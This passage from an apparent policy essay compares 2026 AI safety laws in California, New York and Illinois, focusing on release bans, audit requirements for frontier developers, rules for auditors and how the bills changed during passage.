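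OpenAI tightened its controls without a legal order. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the intrusion and the early findings about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that his work on it was not finished. On September 4, he and two other state lawmakers, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading AI companies to set up an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

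## New York, Illinois and California's 2026 audit laws

New York and Illinois legislators faced the same choices as California's, and what they kept and dropped helps show whether SB 53 was the most that could pass. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the governor had the ban removed. Illinois required yearly outside audits. In September 2026, California returned to auditing with two laws that set rules for auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

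### New York's release ban

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, when SB 53 still had no testing clauses. SB 1047 had inspired both bills, but the RAISE Act stayed closer to it. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the RAISE Act said a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

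It is debatable how much testing this ban would have forced on companies. The Future of Privacy Forum listed it under strict liability, which makes a developer answer for a bad result however careful it was. That is probably too strong, because a court could interpret "unreasonable" by considering what a sensible developer would have done. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* described a much weaker ban, covering only a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. If that was right, a company that ran no tests would never have had to determine whether its model created such a risk.

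New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that lawmakers will amend it in the next session, an arrangement known as a chapter amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to pass her changes in the new year. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed that text and replaced it with an article that repeats much of SB 53 word for word.

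| | June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent $100 million or more on computing power | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Public summary of risk assessments at release | No | Yes |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 |
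| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

Only one condition on release remains. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company, its main owners and three people to contact, and does not cover testing.

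The amendments were Hochul's, but who or what persuaded her is less clear. The industry-backed committee Leading the Future had opposed the bill. President Trump had also just signed his order against state AI laws, in which he complained of the prospect of "50 discordant" state standards. A New York law that matched California's was harder to attack on that ground. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* said the amendments meant that two of the largest states would have "largely converged".

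New York's law kept some advantages over California's. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds and assessments, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. New York's wording is close to what California dropped in September 2025, and a court could use it against a company whose framework includes nothing specific about testing. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write regulations, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. In principle, the department could make companies publish how many attempts their testers made, or whether the testers used a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. No California agency has that power. Enforcement begins in January 2027, so for now this is only a possibility.

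### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Most of it follows the California and New York laws, requiring a published framework, a transparency report at release and incident reports within 72 hours. It adds an audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

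The act applies to large frontier developers, as SB 53 defines them. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company has met its obligations under the act and assesses its internal controls, the procedures and people meant to ensure that it does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A company that fails to have an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that.

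The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of one of California's own audit bills, lists what the Illinois report must contain:

- whether the company has substantially complied with the act
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and advice on improving the company's compliance processes
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
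- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditors saw
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest

The auditor must also have technical expertise in frontier model safety and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job.

For the items on this list, the auditor judges whether the company followed the act and its own framework, not whether its tests were good enough. Even that check would be a large improvement on SB 53, under which nobody outside the company routinely sees the records.

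Suppose Osprey, the invented frontier company, promises in its framework to make 150 attempts at a hacking test before each release, but its testers stop at 100. An Illinois auditor could find this by comparing the framework with the test logs, and would have to report a material deviation. The act also requires a summary of the company's risk assessments, which the auditor can check against the results. If Osprey reported that its model solved three biology problems when it solved nine, the auditor could catch that.

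If Osprey instead promises 20 attempts without specialist hacking tools and makes exactly 20, the auditor should find that it complied. That thin test would have fallen short of reasonable care under SB 1047, but it doesn't deviate from Osprey's framework. Readers may still take a clean report to mean that an expert has found the model safe.

The audit also slightly strengthens companies' existing incentive to be vague, since someone now checks every precise promise each year. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that commitments such as saying a company "may" seek outside advice "cannot be meaningfully audited". Google DeepMind's framework uses this kind of wording about outside evaluators. The audit clause deleted from SB 53 would have required the auditor to point out such passages. The committee's list for Illinois has no such item, although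 an auditor could still raise the problem when describing its methods.

An audit might help more when a framework is ambiguous than when it is empty. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to choose an interpretation of OpenAI's rules, or at least explain the disagreement, before reporting on compliance. OpenAI would have paid the auditor, but the report would still have provided a third opinion from someone who had seen the internal documents.

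Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has written any for frontier AI. Illinois has left about a year and a half for them to develop, and the NYU center suggests that the emergency management agency could help by publishing non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

### California's auditors without an audit

California's Legislature repeatedly wrote audit requirements into AI bills and then removed them. It did so with SB 53, and according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier versions of bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care AI would also have required independent audits. As of July 2026, no AI bill requiring an independent audit had become law in California.

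The committee found a likely explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. They wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures and no rules for auditors' professional conduct. The committee accepted their account and concluded that the main obstacle was the missing framework for auditors rather than a lack of interest in audits. However, lawmakers had deleted SB 53's audit requirement even though its 2030 start left time to build a framework. The argument still suggested regulating auditors first and deciding later whether anyone had to use them.

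Newsom signed two AI auditing bills on September 9, 2026. One of them, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. It does not regulate developers. An earlier version also let members of the public report misconduct by an auditor, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that running that program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

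SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a more select group called independent verification organizations. These are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognized as expert in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its criteria for recognizing these organizations and its procedures for suspending them. An organization may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fee can't depend on the result. It must also send the agency and the Legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods.

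The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require a developer to engage one of these organizations or "to undergo a covered AI audit". *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". It also credits the law with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations", which the working group on frontier models had called essential, but the law only provides for organizations that could carry them out. Bauer-Kahan's remark that industry can't "simply grade its own homework" also goes further than the two laws, because a frontier developer in California can still evaluate its own models.

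Earlier versions of SB 813 gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer for outside assessment. In 2025, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have had courts in injury lawsuits presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the victim proved otherwise. This would also have let private certifiers sell legal protection. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. SB 1047 had treated the quality of a company's protocol in much the same way.

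Lawmakers also dropped the part of SB 813 that came closest to judging tests. The June 2026 version would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard would have covered whether a company's safeguards were adequate and whether its model's level of risk was appropriate. The Chamber objected that a seven-member commission could not have the expertise to write standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and no advanced standard, though the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

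#### Why AI companies might support these laws

The committee noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly backed the Illinois bill. Their reasons for also backing California's two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, must be partly inferred, though Anthropic's proposals make its interest fairly clear. In June 2026 the company released a policy framework that called for published standards for evaluators, a possible licensing system, and government or pooled money to keep evaluators independent of the companies they assess. The California bills provide a version of the standards but no money.

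Both companies also have practical reasons to support SB 813. Illinois will require them to hire auditors in 2028, and they would be better off choosing from a recognized profession than defending the credentials of a firm nobody had vetted. SB 813 directs the agency to let companies reuse, as far as practicable, audits they commissioned to meet similar requirements elsewhere. An audit may also help in court. The bill imposes no duty on developers, so they give up very little by supporting it.

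### The audit clauses side by side

The table compares the 2026 laws with the enrolled SB 1047. New York's amended law has no audit clause. Advocates had pushed for one there too, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

| | SB 1047, enrolled 2024 (vetoed) | New York RAISE Act, amended | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
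| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, yearly | No | Yes, yearly | No |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | None | January 1, 2028 | Criteria for verification organizations due by January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | None | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Auditors |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with every duty, including reasonable care | None | Compliance with the act and the company's framework, and internal controls | Internal controls needed to comply with state law, or a model's risks, if a company asks |
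| Are the tests good enough? | Yes, through the reasonable care standard | None | No | Possibly, in a voluntary risk assessment |
| Rules for auditors | Binding state rules, due January 2027 | None | General auditing standards and best practices | State registry and criteria |
| Report | Redacted version public | None | Redacted version and summary public | No duty to publish results |
| Penalty for skipping the audit | Court order, with a fine only after harm or an imminent threat | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

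The California and Illinois laws may work together. California's criteria for verification organizations are due by the day Illinois audits begin, and Illinois has no detailed rules of its own for auditors. A company could hire a firm that California has recognized to do the audit Illinois requires. The published report would also be useful to California, because most large developers will probably use the same framework in both states. If an auditor found that Osprey had skipped a promised test, California's Attorney General could read about it and seek a fine under SB 53.

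### What changed after 2024

The vote counts show how much legislative support for compulsory audits had grown. SB 1047, which included audits, passed the California Assembly by 48 to 16 in 2024. In May 2026 the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its sponsors included the Republican leaders of both chambers. The substance of the bill went through in a little over two weeks, from the first amendment on May 11 to the House vote on May 27. SB 813 passed the California Assembly by 67 to 6.

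The companies' positions had also changed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked for a law that would punish a poor safety protocol only after a catastrophe. Anthropic had written that spring that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement one day, but that it wasn't yet obvious what standards would be appropriate. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models with airplanes. He wrote that a qualified third party should have to test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. His proposal goes further than the enrolled SB 1047, which left the developer to run the tests and decide on release.

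Neither company's support can explain the Illinois vote by itself, and Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to decide what reasonable care meant. By 2026, SB 53 was law and the large developers had published frameworks, so an auditor had only to compare a company's conduct with its own framework, which is a much more manageable job. This probably made the Illinois audit requirement easier to enact, and it also explains why the audit doesn't cover whether the tests were any good.

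The California and New York legislatures both voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but each state's governor prevented the ban from taking effect. Illinois's law doesn't include such a ban. None of the three states requires a company to test with reasonable care or to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, both of which SB 1047 would have required.

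The idea of judging adequacy has reappeared in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft under which federally licensed verification organizations would check large developers twice a year. These organizations would have access to staff and unredacted records. They would verify compliance and assess whether a company's framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), the text dated July 22, applies the adequacy review to "very large" frontier developers. Virginia has told state officials to study whether a system of verification organizations is feasible, according to DLA Piper (2026).
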